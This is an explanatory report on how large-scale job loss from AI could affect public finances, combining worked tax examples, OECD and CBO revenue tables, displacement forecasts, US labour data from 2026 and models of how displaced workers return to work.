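# Large-scale job loss from AI: whether the economy can absorb it, and what it does to public finances

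## How job loss reaches the government's budget

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do a large part of the work people are now paid to do, though economists disagree about how much, how fast, and whether the people who lose that work will find other jobs. Personal income tax and social security contributions supply about half of all tax revenue in the average rich country, and most of that money comes out of pay. People who lose their pay also tend to need state support, so large-scale job loss could cut a government's income and raise its spending in the same year. It could also come with faster growth and larger profits, which bring in tax too.

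### One replaced worker

Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year to employ a single, childless worker on an average wage. In the average member country of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich economies, about $35,100 of that goes to the government in income tax and employee and employer social security contributions, minus any cash benefits. This is based on the 2025 rate reported in The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). Now suppose the company replaces the worker with an AI service that does the same work for $30,000 a year.

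The government loses $35,100 a year in tax on the wage. It also collects less sales tax or value added tax (VAT), since the worker has less to spend. If the worker qualifies for benefits, public spending rises, say by $20,000 over the first year. Meanwhile, the company's costs fall by $70,000. If it keeps its prices the same, that is extra profit, and a government that collects 20 percent of profits gets $14,000 back. The AI supplier spends its $30,000 on electricity, chips and staff and keeps the rest as profit, some of which a foreign government may tax. Excluding the lost sales tax or VAT and any tax on the supplier's $30,000, the budget is $41,100 worse off in the first year and $21,100 worse off in each year after the benefits run out.

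Falling prices can wipe out the $14,000. If rival companies buy the same AI service, they undercut one another until the $70,000 has passed from shareholders to customers. The customers' savings are not taxed as income, so the government collects something only when they spend the money on other things. Competition can also push the price of AI services down to what they cost to run (at-cost pricing), leaving the suppliers little profit to tax. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the US research institute RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) add that broad price cuts could shrink revenue in money terms, but not government debt, even if the economy produces as much as before.

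All of this assumes the worker stays out of work. If the worker soon finds another job at the same pay, the government collects its $35,100 again, keeps whatever it gains from the company's profit, and comes out ahead.

Displacement and unemployment are distinct. Displacement is the loss of a job or of paid tasks because AI now does the work, whether or not the person finds other work. Absorption is the movement of displaced workers into other paid work, and it matters how many make the move, how fast and at what pay. An unemployed person has no job and is looking for one. Someone who has given up looking or retired early has left the labour force and no longer counts in the unemployment rate.

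AI could push more people out of the labour force than into unemployment. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a severe US scenario in which AI raises the unemployment rate by 2 percentage points and lowers the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who work or look for work, by 4 points. A government that tracked only unemployment would miss most of those job losses. It might also budget for the wrong benefits, since unemployment insurance usually runs out within months or a few years, while an early pension or a disability benefit can last for decades.

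### The terms of the calculation

To get from one worker to a whole budget, analysts use shares of national income. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, and the rest is the capital share. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, puts the US labour share at 57 percent in 2023. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, puts wages and salaries alone at 42.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025. Wider measures add items such as employers' pension and health contributions, so figures from two studies are directly comparable only if both use the same measure.

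A tax base is the income, spending or property that a government taxes. An effective tax rate is the share of income that people or companies actually pay in tax after all reliefs, and it can differ widely from the rate set in law. The US corporate tax rate is 21 percent, but in 2025 corporate tax receipts were 1.5 percent of GDP and domestic corporate profits were 11.3 percent, so receipts were about 13 percent of profits. The gap is partly due to reliefs and partly because the owners of many smaller companies pay the tax on their own returns instead. Shareholders also owe tax on dividends and on gains from selling shares, so the total tax on profits is higher than 13 percent. Payroll taxes alone, however, took about 14 percent of wages, before any income tax.

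Profit also has two parts. The normal return is the minimum profit that makes an investment worthwhile. For example, if a company could earn 5 percent elsewhere, it needs $50,000 a year from $1 million of servers. Any profit above that is rent, which a company may earn because it has market power or owns scarce land. At-cost pricing removes the rent and leaves, at most, the normal return, so the amount of taxable AI profit depends heavily on how many companies can offer good AI.

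The last term is the primary deficit, which is government spending, excluding interest on debt, minus revenue. The US federal government ran a total deficit of $1,775 billion in 2025. Interest was $970 billion of that, and the primary deficit was the other $805 billion, or 2.7 percent of GDP.

### The budget in one line

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, put these pieces together in an identity, an equation that is true by definition. They wrote it for European countries, which tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for health care and education out of taxes. Every item is a share of value added, roughly the same thing as national income:

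primary deficit = public services − (labour tax rate × labour share) − (capital tax rate × capital share) − (consumption tax rate × private consumption) − residual

The model has no separate investment, so private consumption is the part of value added that does not go to public services. The residual is all other taxes minus cash benefits and other government spending.

Suppose a country has a labour share of 60 percent and, using round numbers for illustration, taxes labour income at 40 percent, capital income at 20 percent and private consumption at 15 percent. AI then moves 5 percentage points of value added from labour to capital.

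| Percent of value added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 20 | 20 |
| Labour tax (40% of 60, then of 55) | 24 | 22 |
| Capital tax (20% of 40, then of 45) | 8 | 9 |
| Consumption tax (15% of 80) | 12 | 12 |
| Residual | −26 | −26 |
| Primary deficit | 2 | 3 |

The government loses 2 points of labour tax and gains 1 point of capital tax, so the shift costs it 1 point of value added. This loss equals the fall in the labour share multiplied by the gap between the two tax rates: 5 × (40% − 20%) = 1. If the government taxed both kinds of income at the same rate, the shift would cost it nothing. To recover the lost point without raising taxes, this country would have to cut public services by about 0.87 points of value added. The cut can be smaller than 1 point because private consumption rises to replace the public services, and the government taxes private consumption.

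Bastani and colleagues assume full employment throughout this example, and by displacement they mean tasks passing from people to capital. A government can therefore lose revenue relative to the economy while unemployment stays the same. The assumption also leaves out the cost of more people claiming unemployment benefits. Bastani and colleagues include these benefits in the residual, which they hold steady as a share of value added, and they note that the strain on the budget would be greater if payments to displaced workers grew faster than the economy.

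The identity's accuracy also depends on the tax rates used in it. One standard method, which the OECD (2025) describes in a study of personal income tax, adds employees' income tax on their earnings to social security contributions and divides the sum by employees' total pay. This gives an average rate, but income tax usually takes a larger share from high earners. If AI replaces lawyers and software developers before it replaces cleaners, the revenue loss will be larger than the average rate suggests.

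### What government revenue rests on

This table shows how exposed the US federal government is to job loss. The figures for 2024 come from *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026), by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits. The figures for later years come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

| US federal revenue, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
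|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,426 | 2,656 | 2,751 |
| Payroll taxes | 1,709 | 1,748 | 1,826 |
| Corporate income taxes | 530 | 452 | 404 |
| Customs duties | 77 | 195 | 418 |
| Other | 176 | 183 | 197 |
| Total | 4,918 | 5,235 | 5,596 |
| Individual and payroll taxes, share of total | 84% | 84% | 82% |

RAND has published two different figures for the share of federal revenue that comes from labour. Price and Suresh write that 84 percent of revenue in 2024 came from individual income and payroll taxes, and describe both as collected from labour income. Wenger (2026), writing with Carter Price and Monique Martineau in the RAND brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, puts the share from taxes on labour at about two-thirds. The table confirms that the two taxes add up to 84 percent of revenue, but not all of that comes from labour, because individual income tax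 also falls on dividends, interest, capital gains, pensions and the profits of many businesses. Subtracting payroll taxes from Wenger's two-thirds of revenue implies that about two-thirds of individual income tax comes from wages.

Other evidence fits the lower figure better. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that 67 percent of federal receipts from October to April was tax withheld at source, mostly from pay. This is a rough check, since some of that tax was withheld from pensions and the period includes the April filing deadline. Across the 29 countries in the OECD study, personal income tax averages 8.6 percent of GDP, including 6.0 percent of GDP from tax on employees' earnings. Brookings' *Future tax policy* gives a somewhat higher US figure, with about three-quarters of federal revenue coming from labour in 2023. No estimate will be exact, because business owners'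 income is part pay for work and part profit.

The range to use for job loss is two-thirds to three-quarters. The rest of individual income tax might even rise. The Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context* points out that receipts rise with asset values as well as with employment, so a stock market boom built on AI could lift income tax revenue for a while even as wages weakened. A crash would reverse that gain.

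Other rich countries also rely on taxing wages, though to different degrees. The next table uses final figures for 2023 from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). They cover all levels of government, so the US row includes state and local taxes.

| | Total tax, % of GDP | Personal income tax, % of total | Social contributions, % of total | Corporate tax, % of total | VAT and other consumption taxes, % of total |
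|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.6 | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 16.6 |
| Germany | 37.3 | 26.4 | 38.4 | 6.0 | 26.7 |
| France | 43.9 | 21.5 | 33.2 | 5.4 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 35.0 | 30.2 | 19.1 | 9.7 | 30.2 |
| Japan | 33.7 | 18.3 | 39.1 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| Denmark | 44.0 | 57.2 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 28.2 |
| OECD average | 33.7 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 31.3 |

The United States and Germany get similar shares of their revenue from personal income tax and social contributions combined, 64 and 65 percent. But Germany collects far more tax relative to GDP, so those two sources bring in about 24 percent of GDP there and 16 percent in the United States. The same percentage fall in wages would therefore reduce revenue by a larger share of GDP in Germany. Most of these countries have a VAT, which the United States lacks. A VAT taxes spending regardless of who earned the money, so its revenue holds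 up better when income moves from workers to owners, provided the owners spend it at home.

### Less money, or less than the state needs

People discussing AI and tax often don't distinguish between a fall in revenue in money terms and a fall relative to the economy and to what the state has to pay for. Even in ordinary years, the second can happen without the first. In 2024, tax revenue fell as a share of GDP in 13 of the 36 OECD countries with data, but ten of those 13 governments collected more money than the year before. The exceptions were Colombia, Finland and Norway.

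ITIF's simple model suggests that US tax revenue would fall only if the labour share of income dropped sharply. Revenue starts at about $4.7 trillion and would grow to $4.9 trillion a year later if the labour share held at 57 percent. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion, the share would have to drop to about 52 percent within that year. For revenue to stay below that level for a decade, the share would have to drop to roughly 21 percent, which ITIF calls close to implausible. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it counts no extra tax on the capital income that replaces wages.

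The problem with ITIF's test is that it compares future revenue with a fixed dollar amount. The model's growth of roughly 4 percent a year includes inflation, so the same number of dollars buys less each year, and governments' commitments also grow. CBO projects that federal spending will rise from $7.4 trillion in 2026 to $11.4 trillion in 2036. If revenue stayed at its 2026 level of $5.6 trillion, ITIF's test would show no erosion, but the deficit in 2036 would be at least $5.8 trillion.

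With rapid AI growth, federal revenue in 2030 could be up to $216 billion higher than otherwise, according to estimates from John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. Iselin told Axios, in *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), that the government "will be leaving a lot of revenue on the table" without big changes to how it taxes capital income.

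If value added in the worked example grows from 100 to 110 while the labour share falls from 60 to 55 percent, revenue from the three taxes rises from 44 to 47.3. The primary deficit still rises from 2 to 3.3 if public services and the residual grow in line with the economy, but it falls to 1 if the government holds public services at 20. Bastani and colleagues find the same pattern in their model of the European Union, where the deficit widens if public services keep up with what a richer population wants and narrows if they don't.

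## How many jobs could go, and what the data show so far

Every estimate of AI's effect on a government budget starts with an assumption about how many people will lose paid work. Published figures for the United States range from 1 percent of the workforce to more than half of all jobs. Some of that range reflects disagreement about AI, but much of it exists because the figures measure different things.

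### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

The largest numbers usually describe exposure, which is the share of work that AI could speed up or do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure from Eloundou and colleagues (2024). A task counts as fully exposed if a worker with access to a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could do it in half the time or less. It counts as half exposed if that would require extra software built around the model. An accountant with a high score might therefore finish the same accounts in about half the time, but the score would be the same whether her employer then cut staff or took on more clients.

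Other figures count work hours. The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, concluded in November 2025 that existing AI and robots could automate 57 percent of US work hours. Ozimek (2025) reported this under the title *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*, but the figure measures technical potential. Actual time savings have been far smaller. Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* cites an estimate of 1.4 percent of work hours, from a time when 23 percent of workers used AI at work in a given week.

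Teddy Tawil, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces the disagreement among job forecasts to what AI can do, how fast it spreads, how far it substitutes for workers, and how well the economy adapts. Putting invented numbers on each step shows how a large exposure figure can lead to a much smaller fall in employment:

| Step | Assumption | Result in an economy of 100 million full-time workers |
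|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work | 50% of hours | 50 million jobs' worth of hours exposed |
| Employers adopt it | For 40% of those hours | 20 million jobs' worth of hours automated |
| Employers cut staff instead of producing more | For half of the automated hours | 10 million workers displaced |
| Displaced workers find other jobs | 70% of them | Employment falls by 3 million |

A report could put this economy's job loss at 50, 20, 10 or 3 percent, but only the 3 percent figure is a fall in employment. A finance ministry needs the last two rows. The gross displacement of 10 million determines how many people may claim benefits or need retraining. Most of the lost wage tax comes from the net fall of 3 million and any pay cuts for those who found new jobs. If only 40 percent of displaced workers found other jobs, the net fall would double to 6 million, even if AI's capabilities stayed the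 same.

According to gentic.news' *Goldman Sachs Report*, the bank estimated that AI could automate tasks that take up 25 percent of US work hours, but likewise expected it to displace a much smaller share of workers, 6 to 7 percent, over about ten years.

*The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (Office of Senator Sanders, 2025) concludes that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade. Minority staff on a US Senate committee based that figure on ChatGPT's ratings of job descriptions. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so unemployment would pass 60 percent if all of those workers kept looking for jobs and none found one. Ratings of what AI could do cannot support such a forecast without evidence on adoption and on new jobs.

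Forecasts of net employment can mislead in the other direction. McKinsey also projects that AI will automate 30 percent of current work hours and that new jobs will make up for the losses. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that a technology this flexible could do many of the new jobs too. McKinsey's view has precedents. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* points to the 1960s and the late 1990s, when technology raised productivity quickly while the economy stayed at full employment. But the machines of those decades could not do most of the work that the growing economy created, so the two periods are weak evidence against ARI's objection.

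Economists do not seem to treat exposure as a forecast. Karger and colleagues asked them which occupations would grow by 2030 and found no relationship between their answers and the exposure scores. The sample was small, and an occupation can grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population that needs more carers.

### The main scenarios

For the United States, Price and Suresh model a transitional case in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce and a hypothetical one in which it displaces everyone. Dynan and colleagues assume 2 percent fewer workers in a milder scenario and 6 percent fewer in a severe one, but they offer both as illustrations and attach no probabilities to them. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has raised its forecast to about 9 percent of workers. Equitable Growth cites a lower estimate,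 from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that AI could displace as few as 1 to 2 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years.

Each headcount below is the listed percentage of a labour force of 170 million, except for the survey by Karger and colleagues and the last row.

| Scenario | What it counts | Size | Time span | People |
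|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT low estimate | Workers who lose their positions | 1–2% | 20 years | 2–3 million |
| Dynan and colleagues, milder | Fall in number of workers | 2% | About 10 years | 3 million |
| Dynan and colleagues, severe | Fall in number of workers | 6% | Gradual, within 30 years | 10 million |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid AI progress | People out of the labour force because of AI | 4.2% of adults | To 2050 | About 10 million |
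| Goldman Sachs | Displaced workers | 6–7%, now about 9% | About 10 years in the earlier forecast | 10–12 million, now 15 million |
| Price and Suresh | Displaced workers | 10% | Transitional stage | 17 million |
| Amodei's warning | Unemployment rate | 10–20% | By 2030 | 10–27 million more than now |
| China trade shock, for comparison | US manufacturing jobs lost | – | 2000–2007 | 1.5–2 million |

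The China shock, the surge of Chinese imports that followed China's opening to world trade, is a useful yardstick because economists have studied its effects closely. It eliminated between 210,000 and 290,000 US manufacturing jobs a year. The 10 million in the survey by Karger and colleagues is at least five times the China shock's total, but spread over 24 years it comes to about 420,000 a year, roughly one and a half to two times the China shock's pace. Goldman's earlier forecast implies more than a million displaced workers a year. Dynan and colleagues note that AI losses would fall on occupations across the country, while the China shock hit particular places.

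The headcounts for Dynan and colleagues' scenarios are probably too low. The 2 percent figure for the milder scenario adds a 1-point rise in the unemployment rate to a 1-point fall in the participation rate, but these rates are shares of different groups. One point of unemployment is 1 percent of the 170 million people in the labour force, or 1.7 million, while one point of participation is 1 percent of about 270 million adults, or 2.7 million. If participation starts at 62 percent and unemployment at 4 percent, about 4.2 million fewer people have work in the milder scenario. In the severe one, about 13.5 million fewer do, which is 8 percent of workers rather than 6.

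### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues ran the broadest survey of expert opinion, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast the participation rate based on their own view of how AI will develop, then under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, while matching their current cost and reliability. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly employers would use it.

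The median economist expects labor force participation to fall from 62.6 percent in early 2025 to 61.0 percent in 2030 and 58.3 percent in 2050, given their own views on how AI will progress. If AI progresses rapidly, the forecasts are about 59 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. For comparison, participation fell from 63.3 to 60.1 percent in the first two months of the Covid-19 pandemic, but most of that fall was temporary.

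The drop in participation from 62 percent today to 55 percent in 2050 is 7 points, or about 19 million people. Most economists expect some of this drop even if AI progress is slow, largely because the population is ageing. In the slow scenario, participation falls to 59.2 percent. Karger and colleagues attribute only the remaining 4.2 points to AI. That is about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they round down to 10 million. Subtracting all 7 points from a budget baseline that already allows for ageing would count the ageing twice.

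The forecasts also vary widely around the medians. When Karger and colleagues combine all the economists' forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, they find a one-in-ten chance that participation will be below about 45 percent and a one-in-ten chance that it will be about 65 percent or higher, which is above today's level. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The survey closed in February 2026, so that figure doesn't reflect AI progress since then. But Karger and colleagues find that the experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. News of a better model should therefore raise the probability of the rapid scenario more than it changes the job forecast under that scenario.

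### Unemployment and layoffs so far

US unemployment fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0 percent in November 2026, as Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The rate fell because the labour force shrank, by about 178,000 people that month and by 1 million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

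Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, wrote in a research note that the economy is at or near full employment and that few people are left to hire. The pay figures don't fit that explanation well, because employers who are short of workers usually bid up wages, yet hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests instead that high interest rates and inflation are making employers cautious, which, like a shortage of workers, would explain the job losses without AI.

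These figures are far below Amodei's 10 to 20 percent. Even if the million people who left the labour force over the past year were all still looking for work, unemployment would be only about 4.6 percent. His five years run until 2030, so the warning could still come true, but about 10 million more people would have to be unemployed to reach even the bottom of his range. He also warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs (GlobeSt, 2025). That is harder to check, because the official job figures don't separate entry-level jobs from others.

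In the best-known count of AI job losses, Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 US layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). The average was about 5,000 a month, but the October figure was only about 1,200. The total is roughly 0.1 percent of the labour force. The annual rate is about a quarter of the rate at which the US lost jobs to Chinese imports during the China shock.

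Goldman's count includes only cuts that companies publicly announced and blamed on AI, according to *高盛AI报告* (2026), a summary on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. It misses cuts that companies made quietly or attributed to something else. It can also include cuts that would have happened anyway, since AI sounds better to investors than weak sales. CFi.CN adds that companies now cite AI less often and the economy more often. AI may be displacing fewer people, or companies may just be less inclined to blame it.

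Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the 208,000 layoffs with another Goldman estimate, that data-centre building has created 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend. The two figures can't be subtracted to give a net gain of 111,000 jobs, because the layoffs are a running total over three and a half years and the construction figure is the number of extra jobs at one point in time. Many of the people laid off may have found work since, and many of the construction jobs will disappear when the buildings are finished. People who lose jobs in fields such as graphic design are also unlikely to move into construction trades such as electrical work.

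### Jobs that companies never fill

An employer can shrink its workforce without laying anyone off. Suppose a company has 1,000 customer service staff, 15 percent of them leave each year, and it stops replacing them because AI handles their calls. After three years it has 614 staff, and none of the 386 jobs it eliminated appears in a count of layoffs.

The government loses the tax on those 386 wages just as it would after layoffs, but the people affected are hard to see. Many are school leavers and graduates who would have got the jobs. They may take lower-paid work, stay in education or live with their parents. They often have too little work history to claim unemployment insurance, so benefit claims can stay low while the tax base shrinks.

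The US job market in 2026 looks more like one with weak hiring than one with a wave of layoffs. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman expects another year of a "low-hire, low-fire" market. In August, Goldman found clear signs that AI was holding back hiring, but only in a narrow set of industries. According to Wilkins, Goldman wrote in an October memo that the effects had spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

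Weak hiring since 2022 could also have other causes. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates from near zero to above 5 percent between early 2022 and mid-2023. Many technology companies had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap, so they would probably have hired fewer people after 2022 even without ChatGPT.

Comparing workers in the same economy can rule out some of these explanations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) compared young workers in the US occupations most exposed to AI with those in less exposed ones. They found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, and little effect on older workers. By August 2026, their estimate of the gap had reached about 19 percent, reported in a new paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*. Faisal (2026) also cites this estimate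 in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. The evidence as a whole broadly shows an employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations, but no widespread displacement.

A slowdown could produce that gap if it hit exposed occupations harder than others, but not if it hit all young workers equally. Software development, for example, is both highly exposed and common in the companies that had over-hired. A better test of AI's role is whether companies that adopted it cut more young workers than companies that didn't. According to Karger and colleagues, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) ran this test in Denmark and found a similar fall in early-career employment, but no strong link between the fall and a company's own use of AI. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the whole gap, though it predates the latest US results and comes from a different labour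 market.

The effect is harder to see across the whole workforce. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), also reviewed by Karger and colleagues, found that the shares of workers in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI had stayed broadly stable. A fall in employment confined to the youngest workers in some occupations would barely change those shares.

Wage data are ambiguous. Davis (2026), cited by Karger and colleagues, found that US employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has lagged since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. Falling demand for workers would normally push down pay. But if employers stop hiring beginners, average pay can rise because the average includes fewer low-paid workers.

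### Choosing a scenario

The data so far suggest a smaller loss than in all but the lowest scenarios. If layoffs blamed on AI continued at the pace Goldman counted, they would total about 600,000 in ten years, well short of the 3 to 4 million people in the milder scenario from Dynan and colleagues. But Goldman's count leaves out jobs that companies never fill. Only 25 percent of US businesses use AI, according to CFi.CN, so current losses are also a poor guide to what would happen if most businesses used it heavily.

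A finance ministry could therefore reasonably use the milder scenario as a starting point, the severe one with the corrected headcount of 13.5 million, and displacement of 10 percent of the workforce as a stress test. The first two describe a net loss of workers, but the 10 percent is gross displacement, so it needs a separate assumption about how many people find new jobs. Each scenario also needs an assumption about who loses work, because losing a beginner's job reduces tax revenue less than losing a senior one but could reduce earnings for longer.

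The timing of job losses can matter as much as their number. Lichtenberg reports research by Goldman's Joseph Briggs, who found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until recessions. Displacing 10 percent of the labour force evenly over ten years would affect 1.7 million people a year. If half of those losses came in a two-year recession, they would affect more than 4 million people a year, when tax revenue was already falling and other workers were also losing their jobs.

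## Whether displaced workers find other work

A ministry that tests its budget against the displacement of 17 million workers has to estimate how many will find other jobs. Even in a good year, millions of people lose a job, and most find another within months. AI could change how many people lose their jobs, but it could also make new jobs harder to find, which can do more damage to the labour market than additional job losses.

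### Unemployment as a flow

Every month some employed people lose their jobs and some unemployed people find one. The unemployment rate holds steady when the two groups are the same size. If s is the share of employed people who lose their jobs each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find work, the steady rate is:

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

| Lose their job each month (s) | Find work each month (f) | Unemployment rate | Average time out of work |
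|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 25% | 3.8% | 4 months |
| 1.3% | 25% | 4.9% | 4 months |
| 1.3% | 18% | 6.7% | 5.6 months |

The stress test from the previous section, spread evenly over ten years, displaces about 140,000 people a month. That would raise s only from 1.0 to about 1.09 percent. If the displaced workers found work as quickly as anyone else, unemployment would rise from 3.8 to 4.2 percent. If f also fell to 18 percent, unemployment would reach 5.7 percent. Most of the increase from 3.8 percent would come from people taking longer to find work.

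The formula leaves out people who stop looking for work. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites data on Americans who had been out of work for at least six months between 2007 and 2011 and qualified for unemployment insurance. In an average month, 7.8 percent of them found a job and 9.3 percent left the labour force. An analyst who counted everyone leaving unemployment as having found work would put f at 17 percent, more than double the true 7.8 percent.

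The formula also leaves out school leavers who never get a first job, because s includes only people who had a job. And it counts a lawyer who becomes a shop assistant as fully absorbed, although her income tax may fall by more than half.

### Where new work would come from

To explain why f is high or low, which the flow formula can't do, economists often use the task model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In this model, firms assign each task to people or machines. Automation moves some tasks to machines, which reduces demand for workers (displacement). It also lowers costs, so firms produce more and need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Firms also create new tasks in which people produce more for their cost than machines do.

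With invented numbers, and assuming every task earns the same share of income, the steps look like this:

| | Output | Tasks done by people | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| AI takes over some tasks | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Lower costs raise output | 110 | 50% | 55 |
| New tasks appear | 110 | 55% | 60.5 |

Without the new tasks, output would have to rise by 20 percent to bring total pay back to 60. A technology that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces therefore leaves them worse off, because it takes over the same tasks as a much cheaper one but adds little output. New tasks were already failing to keep up with displacement before ChatGPT existed. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that US employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their study partly because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, and fewer new tasks appeared.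 Productivity growth was also weaker.

People who expect AI to leave employment intact usually start by pointing out, correctly, that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed. Farming once employed most people, and its decline did not leave most people idle. But for employment to stay intact, employers would also have to prefer people to AI for the extra work.

The optimists also expect demand to expand as prices fall. Suppose AI halves both the labour needed to prepare a tax return and its price. If customers buy twice as many returns, employment stays the same. If they buy 40 percent more, employment falls by 30 percent. Few households want a second tax return, but demand for cheaper software might well more than double. Even then, the expansion creates jobs only if people still do part of the work. Once AI can write and test the software alone, higher sales require more computing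 but not more workers.

The optimistic case therefore depends mostly on new tasks, but AI may be able to do many of those too, which is ARI's objection to McKinsey's forecast. AI might even learn a new occupation faster than people can train for it.

The usual argument that displaced workers will find other work rests on comparative advantage. While computing power is scarce, firms will use AI where it earns the most and leave other tasks to people, even if AI is better at everything. This logic is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of pay. If AI can do an hour of someone's work for $5, an employer has little reason to pay that person more than $5. Some people would then choose a pension or a benefit over the job, and those who took the job would pay hardly any income tax.

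People seem to prefer other people for some services, such as child care, nursing and teaching. According to *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), manufacturing fell from 14.2 to 9.2 percent of US private employment between 2000 and 2019, while health and education rose from 19.4 to 23.4 percent and leisure and hospitality from 8.7 to 11.3 percent. These industries can take in many workers, though an ageing population explains some of the growth in health care. The preference also protects only the work that customers see, since a patient who insists on a human nurse may not care who prepares the bill.

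The case that displaced workers will find other work is strong if AI does only a limited set of tasks. It is much weaker if AI can learn most new tasks at low cost, because demand for goods and services could then grow without increasing demand for workers.

### When displacement comes too quickly

Displaced workers may be unable to get suitable jobs for years, even if those jobs exist. Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella and the Inter-American Development Bank, compares two economies in which AI eventually takes over the same 35 percent of work. AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use in one economy and 4.4 years in the other. Displacement peaks at 2.625 percent of the workforce a year in the slower economy and 8.75 percent in the faster one.

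Displaced workers may need training, a new credential, career advice or help to move, and an economy can provide these to only so many people at once. Levy Yeyati sets the limit at 2.625 percent of the workforce a year, equal to the slow economy's peak. In the United States that would be about 4.5 million people. The number who get back to work each year depends on the queue, meaning the displaced workers who are still trying:

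returns to work = capacity × (1 − e^(−1.26 × queue ÷ capacity))

The 1.26 is the yearly rate at which displaced workers would return to work if no one else were waiting, which means nine or ten months each on average. With a queue of 2 percent of the workforce, about 1.6 percent of the workforce returns to work each year and the average wait is 15 months. With a queue of 8 percent, only about 2.6 percent returns each year, and the average wait exceeds three years if the queue stays that size.

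Some people instead give up and go on disability benefits or retire early. More do so when the wait is long, and when many other displaced workers have pushed down pay in the jobs they are training for. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8 percent in the slow economy and 26 percent in the fast one.

If the US workforce followed these paths, AI would displace about 54 million people in either case, but lasting exits would total about 4 million on one path and 14 million on the other. These totals are close to the job losses in the milder and severe scenarios of Dynan and colleagues, after the correction in the previous section. The speed of displacement alone could therefore determine whether the loss is manageable or severe.

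The 8 percent is an input to the model, because Levy Yeyati used a January 2024 US survey of displaced workers to choose settings that would reproduce it. In that survey, the share who had left the labour force ranged from 4 percent of those aged 20 to 34 to 18 percent of those aged 55 to 67. Each person was surveyed only once, so some of those who had left may have gone back to work later.

Nobody has measured the capacity limit, as Levy Yeyati acknowledges, and the results depend heavily on it. If capacity is half as large, exits rise from 24 percent in the slow economy to 45 percent in the fast one. Capacity could also be larger than assumed. In the first row of the flow table, about 1.6 million people in the US return to work every month, or nearly 20 million a year, which is more than four times the assumed limit. But many of them return to the kind of job they had before, which bookkeepers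 could not do if AI did the bookkeeping. By comparison, the main federal training programme trained only 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year.

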